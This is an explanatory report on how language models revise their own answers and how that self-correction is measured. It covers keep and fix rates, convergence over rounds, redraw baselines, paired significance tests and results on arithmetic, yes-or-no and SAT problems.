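# How language models correct themselves, and how self-correction is measured

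## What happens when a language model is asked to correct itself?

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from all the text so far. In self-correction, a model answers a question and is then asked to check and improve its own answer. This is easy to try because it needs no further training, and it resembles how people revise a first draft. Researchers have long disputed whether the second answer is better. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) and *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) both found gains in some settings and losses in others.

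### Intrinsic and aided correction

Researchers have used the word "self-correction" for rather different things. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the field, define it broadly, as any procedure that uses language models to refine their responses at answering time, possibly with outside tools or knowledge. Under that definition a model that writes a program, runs it, receives an error message and fixes the bug has corrected itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, separated out a narrower case, intrinsic self-correction, in which the model has only its own abilities to go on. Zhang's version is the most concrete. The second input holds the original question, the previous answer and an instruction to revise, with no retrieved documents, no tool output and no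 hint about whether the answer was right. From here on, "self-correction" means the intrinsic kind unless the text states otherwise. (Some models also reconsider their work within a single response, with nobody asking. That is backtracking, a separate behaviour.)

Outside help can be a code interpreter that reports a failure, a search engine that supplies a fact, or a critique written by a person or another model. The known right answer, which researchers call an oracle, is the easiest form to overlook. Huang and colleagues re-ran earlier experiments in which the experimenters compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the model got it right. The model never receives the key, so each transcript looks like intrinsic self-correction. But because the procedure never asks the model to revise a right answer, accuracy can only rise or stay level, even if the model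 guesses at random on every retry.

The wording of a revision prompt can also give the model extra help. If the first prompt asks for a paragraph and the second adds that it must contain thirty given words, the second prompt has changed the task. Kamoi and colleagues therefore ask that the first answer be the best the model can give with the same information it has when revising. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts introduced no constraint or task detail missing from the first prompt.

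### One exchange, step by step

Huang and colleagues print several complete exchanges in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, works on school arithmetic. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party. She needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up, and each bag costs 2 dollars. The right answer is 12 bags and 24 dollars. In its first answer (round 0), the model subtracted the 4 absent friends to get 12, then multiplied by 0.75, accounting for the absences twice and arriving at 9 bags and 18 dollars.

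The experimenters then sent a self-correction prompt: "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The model's critique arrived at 12 bags and 24 dollars. When asked to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, the model repeated 24 dollars. The critique and revision together made up round 1. Many protocols skip the critique and ask directly for a revised answer, which also counts as one round.

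The model reached the right number, but its critique identified the wrong mistake. The critique marked as an error the statement that Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which matches the question. The actual mistake was discounting twice for the absent friends.

The same prompts also led the model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The problem asked how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days if he eats 2 a day and 4 cost 5 dollars. The model first answered 75 dollars, which is correct. In its review, it again correctly calculated 2.50 dollars a day, but then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and answered 37.50. In a third exchange, the model's first answer of 260 sheep was correct, and the model repeated the calculation and kept it. All three reviews begin by admitting a mistake, but only one of the first answers contained one, so such an admission is poor evidence that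 the model has detected an error.

### What the model receives

Write q for the question, aₖ for the answer in round k, and cₖ for the self-correction prompt in round k. The input at round k is the whole dialogue so far:

xₖ = (q, a₀, c₁, a₁, …, cₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁, cₖ)

The model generates aₖ from this input. At round 1, the input is the question, the first answer and the prompt, plus the critique if the protocol has one. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup in its experiments on toxic and immoral text. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same setup, but also attaches an instruction to the original question. Its earliest instructed answer is therefore not a round 0 in the sense used here, and the round numbers on the two studies'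 curves do not correspond.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training that determine how it turns an input into an output, stay fixed during self-correction. If θ stands for the weights, then aₖ is a draw from the distribution P(aₖ | xₖ, θ), with the same θ in every round. The prompt therefore affects the output only through the context, meaning the text on which the next output depends. The model learns nothing lasting from correcting itself, so if the same question is asked in a new conversation, the model starts again at round 0 with the same chance of making the same error.

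At round 1, the model's first answer is part of its input, and the model has no private record of how it arrived at that answer. The internal numbers it computes for those words depend only on its weights and the text up to that point, so they would be the same if somebody else had typed the same words in the same place.

### From text to the next token

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process these vectors through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain the process through the residual stream, a picture that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The residual stream is a running sum at each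 token's position, to which every layer adds. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update at layer l as:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state, the model's vector for a token after layer l. The attention term adds information from the token's own position and earlier ones. The feed-forward term is computed from that position's vector alone.

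The words of a self-correction prompt can affect the revised answer only through attention. A token's hidden state does not depend on later tokens, so the prompt cannot change the hidden states of the question or the first answer, which come before it. It can change only the critique, if there is one, and the revision.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by their total, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Suppose the amount comes next in the gift-bag answer, and only three tokens are possible. The numbers below are invented.

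| Next token | Logit, round 0 | Probability, round 0 | Logit, round 1 | Probability, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 24 | 2 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

In this example, the longer context raises the logit of "24" by one and lowers that of "18" by one, so "24" now ranks above "18". The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token.

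A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, while at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their unadjusted probabilities. In the table, a model at temperature 1 would have answered correctly about one time in four at round 0, without any self-correction prompt. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 1, so the model's gift-bag correction may be partly due to a lucky second draw. Telling luck from self-correction takes many questions, or many draws on the same question.

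### Where the idea came from

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) established the standard procedure, in which one model writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it using the criticism. Each step had its own prompt with worked examples, the rewriting prompt included all earlier drafts and critiques, and the loop ran at most four times. Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the paper reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. When GPT-4 judged its own dialogue replies, it preferred the refined version 74.6% of the time and the original 25.4%. The reported gain of 49.2 points is the difference between these shares, so it is not the same kind of measure as a rise in a success rate. In mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques there gave the model little to act on, since ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the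 problems was that everything looked good. An unclear first prompt helps explain one of the larger gains. On a task that required a text containing 20 to 30 given words, ChatGPT's coverage of the words rose from 44% to 67%, but Huang and colleagues noticed that the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. When they added that request to the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and refinement lowered coverage to 75.1%. The procedure is still recognised, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) includes it among the methods for improving answers by using more computation when the model responds.

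A month before Self-Refine, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked whether a model will avoid biased answers if the user simply tells it to. They tested dialogue assistants trained on human feedback, with 810 million to 175 billion weights. A typical question describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable with the phone; the right answer is that one cannot tell. They added a sentence to the question: "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." In the largest model this cut the bias score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also wrote out beforehand how it might avoid stereotyping. They concluded that the ability emerges at 22 billion weights. This test supports that threshold only weakly, since the smaller models scored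 near zero on bias even without the instruction. A second test, on the pronouns that models choose for occupations, supports it better, because models of every size showed bias and the instruction reduced it only from 22 billion weights upwards. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold. More importantly for this report, the model never revises an answer in these experiments, because the instruction is part of the original question. The name "moral self-correction" has nevertheless remained in use, and Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues later used the same kind of instruction in a dialogue of several rounds.

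### What can be measured

The model's answers are the easiest thing to measure, because we need only a transcript and a way to score it. We can judge whether revision helps by counting how many wrong answers the model fixes and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

Confidence is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers compute it from output probabilities like those in the table, or ask the model to state it in words. It can change while the answer stays the same, for example if the probability of "24" rises from 0.67 to 0.95 over further rounds. Researchers measure it to learn whether the model is more certain when it is right, or whether repeated asking makes it more certain regardless.

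Researchers can study what happens between the prompt and the new answer by examining the model's hidden states. They can compare these states before and after revision, or alter them to see whether the output changes, which is the stronger test of cause. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so researchers have mostly used small open models. Lee and colleagues used six, with 2.6 to 7 billion weights. Liu and colleagues tracked task performance, uncertainty and hidden states across rounds in one study, but they analyzed the internals of only one model, which had 7 billion weights.

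The tasks also differ. Most measurements of accuracy use reasoning problems with an answer key, while most work on hidden states uses toxic or biased text, often scored by a classifier. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a model completes a violent sentence, is told to make it "clear, respectful, and non-toxic", and produces a version whose toxicity score falls from 0.9751 to 0.0013. The revised sentence still begins with a punch because the supplied fragment did. That instruction names the property the new text should have, whereas the prompt in the gift-bag exchange asks for problems and doesn't indicate which number to write instead. A mechanism that explains the first kind of revision may therefore not explain the second.

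## What does a change in accuracy reveal about self-correction?

Most studies judge self-correction by comparing accuracy before and after revision, but this comparison doesn't show how many errors the model fixed. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 arithmetic problems at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, worked out which changes could produce these totals. GPT-4 may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight right ones, or fixed all nine and spoiled seventeen, or the numbers may fall somewhere in between. Measuring how many it fixed requires comparing the first and second answers to each question.

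### Four outcomes and two rates

A right answer can stay right or become wrong, and a wrong answer can become right or stay wrong, even if the model changes it to a different wrong answer. Zhang counted all four outcomes for a range of open models. The table shows two of Zhang's cases, both with models from Meta's Llama family. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems, and BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

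| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 186 | 2,762 |
| Right to wrong | 44 | 159 |
| Wrong to right | 381 | 122 |
| Wrong to wrong | 708 | 227 |
| Accuracy before | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Accuracy after | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| Keep rate | 80.9% | 94.6% |
| Fix rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |

The keep rate is the share of initially right answers that are still right after revision, here 186 of 230 for the smaller model. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after revision, here 381 of 1,089. The two models have the same fix rate, and the larger one has a much higher keep rate. Yet the larger model lost about a point of accuracy while the smaller one gained 25.5 points, because the smaller model started with 1,089 wrong answers and only 230 right ones, whereas the larger started with 349 wrong and 2,921 right.

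The smaller model's starting accuracy looks suspicious, because an older Llama model of the same size reached 71.0% on GSM8K in another study. Much of the difference may come from the prompt, the length limit or the software that extracts the final answer. Zhang found effects of this kind when checking the results. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after revision, with no fixes and no losses. The software kept the first answer unless the model's output included an explicit request to change it, and this default determined the final answer on 432 questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning in 650 of 1,319 first answers. Such details can change all four counts even if the model's ability to revise stays the same.

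### When revision raises accuracy

Write Acc₀ for accuracy at round 0 and Acc₁ for accuracy after round 1. A share Acc₀ of the questions start out right, and the model keeps some of those. The remaining 1 − Acc₀ start out wrong, and the model fixes some of those. Adding the two groups gives

Acc₁ = Acc₀ × keep + (1 − Acc₀) × fix

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived this identity, numbering the two accuracies 1 and 2. They call the keep rate the Confidence Level and the fix rate the Critique Score. Despite its name, the Confidence Level is about kept answers, and a model can have a high one while being badly wrong about how likely its answers are to be right. Subtracting Acc₀ from both sides gives the condition for a gain:

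(1 − Acc₀) × fix > Acc₀ × (1 − keep)

The left side is the share of all questions that the model fixes, and the right side is the share that it breaks.

Yang and colleagues prompted models to revise their answers by asking the question again. The models they tested are now several generations old, but two of the GSM8K results are still a good illustration. Llama3-8B started at 71.0%, with a keep rate of 91.7% and a fix rate of 44.9%. It fixed 0.290 × 0.449 = 13.0% of all answers and broke 0.710 × 0.083 = 5.9%, so accuracy rose to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6%, with a keep rate of 96.8% and a fix rate of 23.9%. It fixed 1.5% of all answers and broke 3.0%, so accuracy fell to 92.1%.

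GPT-4 Turbo would have needed a fix rate of 46.8% to break even, about twice its actual rate. Reitich rewrites the condition as fix > (1 − keep) × Acc₀/(1 − Acc₀) to show how it depends on starting accuracy. The multiplier Acc₀/(1 − Acc₀) is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a model that changes more than one in nineteen of its right answers to wrong ones loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

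So GPT-4 Turbo's loss doesn't mean that it was worse at revising. With its keep and fix rates and Llama3-8B's starting accuracy, the identity gives a gain of 4.7 points, while Llama3-8B's rates and GPT-4 Turbo's starting accuracy give a loss of 4.9 points. Neither model's rates would stay the same in practice, since the errors left at 94% accuracy are presumably harder than those at 71%. GPT-4 Turbo's fix rate is also imprecise because it is based on about 96 wrong answers, many of them to the same questions. Yang and colleagues drew three answers to each of 500 questions, and 93.6% of the answers were correct.

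### A single score

Comparing models on two rates is awkward when each model is ahead on one. Yang and colleagues therefore proposed a relative self-correction score, which places Acc₁ between a worst and a best case. They assume that fix ≤ Acc₀ ≤ keep. In other words, a model that has just answered a question correctly is at least as likely as usual to be right on the second attempt, and a model that has just answered wrongly is at most as likely as usual. In the worst case, keep equals Acc₀ and fix is zero, so Acc₁ = Acc₀². In the best case, keep is 1 and fix equals Acc₀, so Acc₁ = 2Acc₀ − Acc₀². The score is the position of the actual Acc₁ between these limits:

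score = (Acc₁ − Acc₀²) / (2Acc₀ − 2Acc₀²)

Llama3-8B scores 0.67 on GSM8K and GPT-4 Turbo 0.38. A score of 0.5 means no change.

The formula simplifies to 0.5 + (Acc₁ − Acc₀) / (2Acc₀(1 − Acc₀)). The score is the ordinary gain in accuracy, rescaled for the starting point, and it adds no information beyond the two accuracies. A model that never changes an answer scores 0.5, and so does a model that corrects a hundred wrong answers and makes a hundred correct ones wrong.

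The assumption can also fail. In Yang and colleagues' own table, GPT-4 Turbo starts at 85.0% accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, but has a keep rate of only 81.7%, even though they write that their results support the assumption. Zhang's smaller Llama model violates the other half of the inequality, since its fix rate is twice its starting accuracy. Its score is 1.39, on a scale that should end at 1.

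### Prompts that trade one rate for the other

If a model's keep rate and fix rate were fixed, the wording of the request would have little effect on them. Yang and colleagues tried three self-correction prompts on Llama3-8B. The first repeated the question, the second told the model its answer was probably correct, and the third began "Are you sure?" and asked it to reconsider. Results are averaged across GSM8K, BoolQ and MMLU (a collection of multiple-choice exam questions).

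| Self-correction prompt | Keep rate | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 90.9% | 29.3% |
| Urges confidence | 96.2% | 14.6% |
| Urges criticism | 67.8% | 48.7% |

Urging confidence raised the keep rate by 5.3 points and halved the fix rate. Urging criticism raised the fix rate by 19.4 points and lowered the keep rate by 23.1 points. The prompts would produce this pattern if they affected only how willing the model was to change its answers, and not how well it told right answers from wrong ones. Neither prompt improved accuracy over repeating the question. On GSM8K, the identity gives an accuracy of 78.1% for repeating the question, 75.9% for urging confidence and 69.1% for urging criticism. The last is below the starting accuracy of 71.0%.

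These results come from one model on three benchmarks, and two of the three fix rates behind each average should be read with caution. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer fixes it. With the critical prompt, the model fixed 62.3% of its wrong answers on BoolQ but also changed 45.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. For BoolQ and MMLU, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from output probabilities instead of counting answers. Their printed formula for the fix rate leaves out a division by the probability that the first answer was wrong. If their code follows the formula, the fix rates for these two benchmarks are too low.

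Zhang found a similar trade-off on BoolQ with 11 models and five prompts, keeping each model's first answers the same across prompts. The more forceful instructions to switch answers added more newly wrong answers than newly right ones. Average accuracy fell under all five prompts, but least under the neutral one.

### What repeated rounds would do

A low gain after one round might still grow over many. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, assume that the keep and fix rates are the same in every round. The identity then links each round to the one before it. With α = keep − fix,

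Accₜ = α × Accₜ₋₁ + fix

Accuracy stops changing when it reaches a value U for which U = α × U + fix. Solving for U gives

U = fix / (1 − keep + fix)

Subtracting the equation for U from the one for Accₜ leaves Accₜ − U = α × (Accₜ₋₁ − U). Each round therefore multiplies the distance from U by α, and after t rounds

Accₜ = U − αᵗ × (U − Acc₀)

For Llama3-8B on GSM8K, α is 0.468 and U is 0.449/0.532, or about 84%. For GPT-4 Turbo, α is 0.729 and U is 0.239/0.271, or about 88%. The formula then predicts these curves:

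| Round | Llama3-8B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.0% | 93.6% |
| 1 | 78.1% | 92.1% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| 5 | 84.1% | 89.3% |
| Limit | 84.4% | 88.2% |

Yang and colleagues call U an upper bound, but "limit" is a better word because GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy approaches it from above. The limit depends on the prompt but not on the starting accuracy. When they supplied Llama3-8B with first answers chosen to set its starting accuracy anywhere from 0 to 100%, its accuracy converged to the same value each time. The critical prompt's rates on GSM8K put the limit at about 68%, below Llama3-8B's starting accuracy. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy did decline round after round when the prompt contained "Are you sure?".

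The limit is sensitive to small errors in the rates. If GPT-4 Turbo's keep rate were 97.8% instead of 96.8%, its limit would be 91.6% instead of 88.2%. Its fix rate is also based on few wrong answers, so the 88% is little more than an illustration.

A larger worry is that the formula assumes constant rates. These rates are averages over many questions, and the mix of questions behind each average changes from round to round. For a single question in the 2025 experiments, it is reasonable to assume that the chances of keeping and fixing stay the same, because the model saw only its previous answer in each round, not the whole dialogue.

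A model might start at 50% accuracy on each of two equally large groups of questions and never change a right answer to a wrong one. Each round, it fixes half of its remaining errors in the first group and none in the second. Its overall fix rate in the first round is 25%, and since its keep rate is 100%, the formula predicts that accuracy will climb to 100%. But the fix rate falls to 17% in the second round, because errors the model can't fix make up a larger share of those that remain. Accuracy levels off at 75% because the errors in the second group are never fixed.

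Yang and colleagues checked the assumption directly only for Llama3-8B, whose keep and fix rates stayed nearly constant. They also plotted predicted and measured accuracy over five rounds for some pairings of eight models and eight benchmarks, and judged from the plots that the two agreed well. This supports using the formula to predict accuracy over a few rounds, but five rounds may be too few to reveal errors that the model never fixes.

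Reitich provides less direct evidence that the mix of questions matters. In those experiments, one model re-solved arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity with access to another model's worked solution, so this was aided correction. For one pair of models, keep and fix rates pooled over all levels predicted accuracy on new problems with an average error of 0.8 points when the mix of levels stayed the same. The average error rose to 7.1 points when the test set contained only one level. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

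### The redraw baseline

When a model has a fix rate of 45%, it may have corrected some of those answers by chance on a second attempt, without finding the mistake.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and a model answers each of the 100 easier ones correctly with probability 0.9 and each of the 100 harder ones with probability 0.3. Its first answers will be right on about 90 + 30 = 120 questions, or 60%. Suppose the model then discards those answers and draws new ones. It will again be right on about 81 of the 90 easier questions it first got right and 9 of the 30 harder ones, which is a keep rate of 90/120 = 0.75. It will now also be right on about 9 of the 10 easier questions it first got wrong and 21 of the 70 harder ones, which is a fix rate of 30/80 = 0.375. The new answers are right on about 90 + 30 = 120 questions, so accuracy is still 60%.

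In general, if pᵢ is the chance of a right answer to question i, a redraw has a keep rate of mean(pᵢ²) / mean(pᵢ) and a fix rate of mean(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / mean(1 − pᵢ). The fix rate is above zero whenever the model gets any question right only some of the time. Expected fixes and losses are equal, so expected accuracy doesn't change and the relative self-correction score is 0.5.

A fix rate alone is therefore weak evidence of self-correction, and a keep rate below 100% is weak evidence that revision did harm. Llama3-8B's gain of 7.1 points is better evidence, because sampling a second answer under identical conditions would on average have gained nothing. But the conditions are rarely identical. A second prompt may lead to longer reasoning or a tidier final answer, and either could raise accuracy even if the model ignores its first answer. The natural baseline is a fresh answer to the same question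 from the same model, with the same settings and length limit, but without showing it the first answer. If revision does no better than this baseline, seeing the first answer did not help the model.

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison with five models, giving each test ten times in both versions. On MalAlgoQA, a four-choice mathematics test, four models showed no statistically significant difference between revision and fresh answers. The fifth, Claude-3.5, did worse when revising, scoring 80.9% against 82.9% for fresh answers. On TISER, a test of reasoning about the order of events, the other four models again showed no clear difference, but Claude-3.5 did better when revising, scoring 54.8% against 53.0%. The paper states that there was no significant gain, but its table marks this one as significant (p = 0.002). The gain remains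 significant, though only just, after correcting for all fifteen comparisons in the table. It is small, at four or five questions out of 250.

On a third task, guessing the star rating that goes with a film review, all five models' ratings moved further from the true rating when they revised. Part of this loss may come from the prompt, which presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A milder wording reduced the loss on this task but did not remove it. Because the prompt attributes the model's answer to someone else, the setup is close to self-correction but not quite the same.

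Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, and a user could instead use that computation to generate several fresh answers and take a majority vote. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared a vote over eight fresh answers with a vote over eight answers that the model had criticised and revised four times. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with fresh answers and 58.0% with revised ones. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% and 56.2%. But each revision cycle takes three calls to the model, so the revised vote used 104 calls per question, while the fresh vote used 8. A matched test would give the fresh answers the same amount of computation.

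### Testing paired answers

Even a real comparison can mislead if chance explains the difference. The two sets of answers are to the same questions, and McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, makes use of this. It ignores every question on which the two answers are both right or both wrong. Among the rest, if revision has no overall effect, fixes and losses should be equally common, like heads and tails. The test statistic is

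(fixes − losses)² / (fixes + losses)

and a value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. With only a handful of changed answers, an exact coin-toss calculation is safer.

Zhang reports the counts but not McNemar's test. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ had 122 fixes and 159 losses, which gives a statistic of 37²/281 = 4.87 and a p-value of about 0.03. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give a p-value of about 0.15 and not detect the decline. Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K had 27 fixes and 31 losses, which gives a statistic of 0.28 and a p-value of about 0.6, so chance could easily produce its small drop.

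A redraw also produces equal numbers of fixes and losses on average, so a significant result is evidence that the second answers differ in quality from a plain redraw of the first. To find out whether seeing the first answer helped, researchers can apply the same test to the revised answer and the fresh answer. The test needs one independent pair per question, so three draws on each of 500 questions, as in the GPT-4 Turbo experiment, do not count as 1,500 pairs.

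### Detecting, locating and correcting errors

When a wrong answer stays wrong, the model may have missed the error, noticed a problem but blamed the wrong step, or found the right step but failed to fix it. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tried to separate these failures. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li then took only the wrong solutions and asked each model to say whether its solution was correct, to fix it unaided, and to fix it with a hint about where the error was.

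| Model | Wrong solutions | Judged wrong | Fixed unaided | Fixed with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

DeepSeek, the most accurate of the three models at 94%, fixed the smallest share of its errors. Li calls this a paradox and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. That may be true, but DeepSeek made only 30 errors, too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for its fix rate runs from 6 to 35%, which overlaps those of GPT-3.5 (20 to 34%) and Claude (22 to 37%). Three more fixes would have put DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. Li's supporting evidence is a breakdown of error types in which each model labelled its own mistakes. DeepSeek's shares of 44, 33 and 22% do not match any division of 30 errors,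 so the labels seem to cover only some of them.

In Li's table, location hints coincided with far fewer fixes for two of the three models, but DeepSeek went from 5 fixes to 8, which contradicts Li's claim that the hints hurt all three. The hints came from the models' own guesses about where the error was, and Li does not report how often those guesses were right. A wrong hint could easily send a model to the wrong step, so accurate hints could still be useful.

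Claude-3-Haiku fixed almost three times as many errors as it detected, which is consistent with it mostly solving the problem again. The results for repeated attempts are also consistent with this. Within three rounds, GPT-3.5 fixed 67.9% of its errors and Claude fixed 60.8%. If each round were an independent attempt at the model's one-round fix rate, GPT-3.5 would fix 61% of its errors within three rounds and Claude would fix 64%.

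Li tested only wrong solutions, so the detection figures don't include a false-alarm rate. A model that calls every solution incorrect would score 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could come from good judgement or from a tendency to call solutions incorrect, and distinguishing the two would require testing it on correct solutions as well.

Tao and colleagues did include right answers. On MalAlgoQA, their models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, which they take as a sign that the models detect their errors. But a redraw also changes wrong answers more often than right ones. In the 200-question example, it changes 25% of the right answers and at least 37.5% of the wrong ones, and the gap widens if the model is nearly certain on most questions and guesses on a few. The ratio would count as evidence of detection only if it exceeded the ratio that a redraw produces.

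Their separate test of correction gives clearer evidence. They told each model whether its first answer was right or wrong, but not which answer was right, so the model didn't have to detect its own errors. A model that drops its rejected answer and guesses among the other three options would fix 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3% and Claude-3.5 37.2%, while GPT-4o, at 33.4%, did no better than guessing. Mistral-Large and Llama-3.1-405B fixed only about 17%, so even when told they were wrong, they usually repeated the same answer or chose another wrong one. All five models still ended up more accurate than when they revised without this feedback, though the weaker ones gained mostly by leaving right answers alone.

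## When does self-correction make answers more accurate?

In 2023, Huang and colleagues re-ran early self-correction experiments on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both with and without using an answer key to decide when to stop. The models had up to two rounds, each with a critique and a new answer. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and HotpotQA, whose factual questions each require several facts.

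| | First answer | Key stops the loop | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

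When the models corrected themselves without the answer key, their accuracy never rose above its starting point. Some of the drops are small enough to be chance, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA). Chance doesn't explain GPT-3.5's large drop on CommonsenseQA, where it answered 1,221 questions.

The biggest gain with the answer key, from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, is only slightly more than guessing would produce. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed on every retry, without repeating a rejected option, would on average fix half of its errors within two tries and reach 87.9%.

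Huang and colleagues also tried three wordings of the critique prompt on two other models. None improved accuracy, but the size of the loss varied a lot. After one round of self-correction on GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% with one wording and only to 58.0% with another.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" tested whether majority voting makes better use of extra computation than multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's solutions. Debate is close to self-correction but gives each copy more to look at. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% with a single answer, 83.0% after a debate that used nine responses, and 88.2% with a majority vote over nine independent answers. A vote over three answers scored 82.5%, nearly matching the debate.

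### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues argued in their 2024 survey that researchers had been using the term "self-correction" for studies of different questions. One is whether a model can improve its best first answer by itself. Testing this requires a strong first prompt, no access to the correct answers, and a comparison of accuracy before and after correction. Another is whether the model can improve that answer with outside help. A third is whether the final answer is better than other methods would have produced, which requires a baseline that uses a similar amount of computation. A model can improve its first answer by itself and still do no better than this baseline. Kamoi and colleagues also recommend measuring the critiques directly, for example by how often they detect an error.

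By these standards, they found no convincing case up to May 2024 of a model correcting itself through prompting alone on general tasks. They judged some detoxification experiments unfair because the first prompt had not asked for harmless text. This criticism matters for the research on hidden states because much of that research uses detoxification.

Self-correction may make answers more accurate when checking is much easier than answering. If a model lists politicians born in New York, it can check each name separately. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can check a solution by doing the arithmetic.

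### When checking is easier than solving

A small Boolean formula shows how large the difference can be. Take three variables, x, y and z, each either true or false, and four conditions, called clauses, that must all hold:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or y)

Suppose a model proposes x true, y false and z true. It checks this assignment one clause at a time. The first three clauses hold, but the fourth fails because x is true and y is false. Finding a solution from scratch could mean trying all eight combinations, since only one works (x false, y true, z false). Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations, so 20 variables give more than a million, but checking one combination still takes one step per clause.

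A failed check doesn't show how to repair the answer. For example, making y true satisfies the fourth clause but breaks the third, and making x false breaks the first. But checking does protect right answers, because a model that checks every clause of a working solution correctly finds no error that would prompt a change.

Stav and colleagues tested five models on 234 problems of this kind, called SAT (satisfiability) problems. Every formula had a solution, and the researchers told the models this in the first prompt. In the second prompt, they gave each model its own answer and asked it to verify each clause and correct any errors. The last two columns of this table are shares of all 234 formulas.

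| | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 14.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0.0% |

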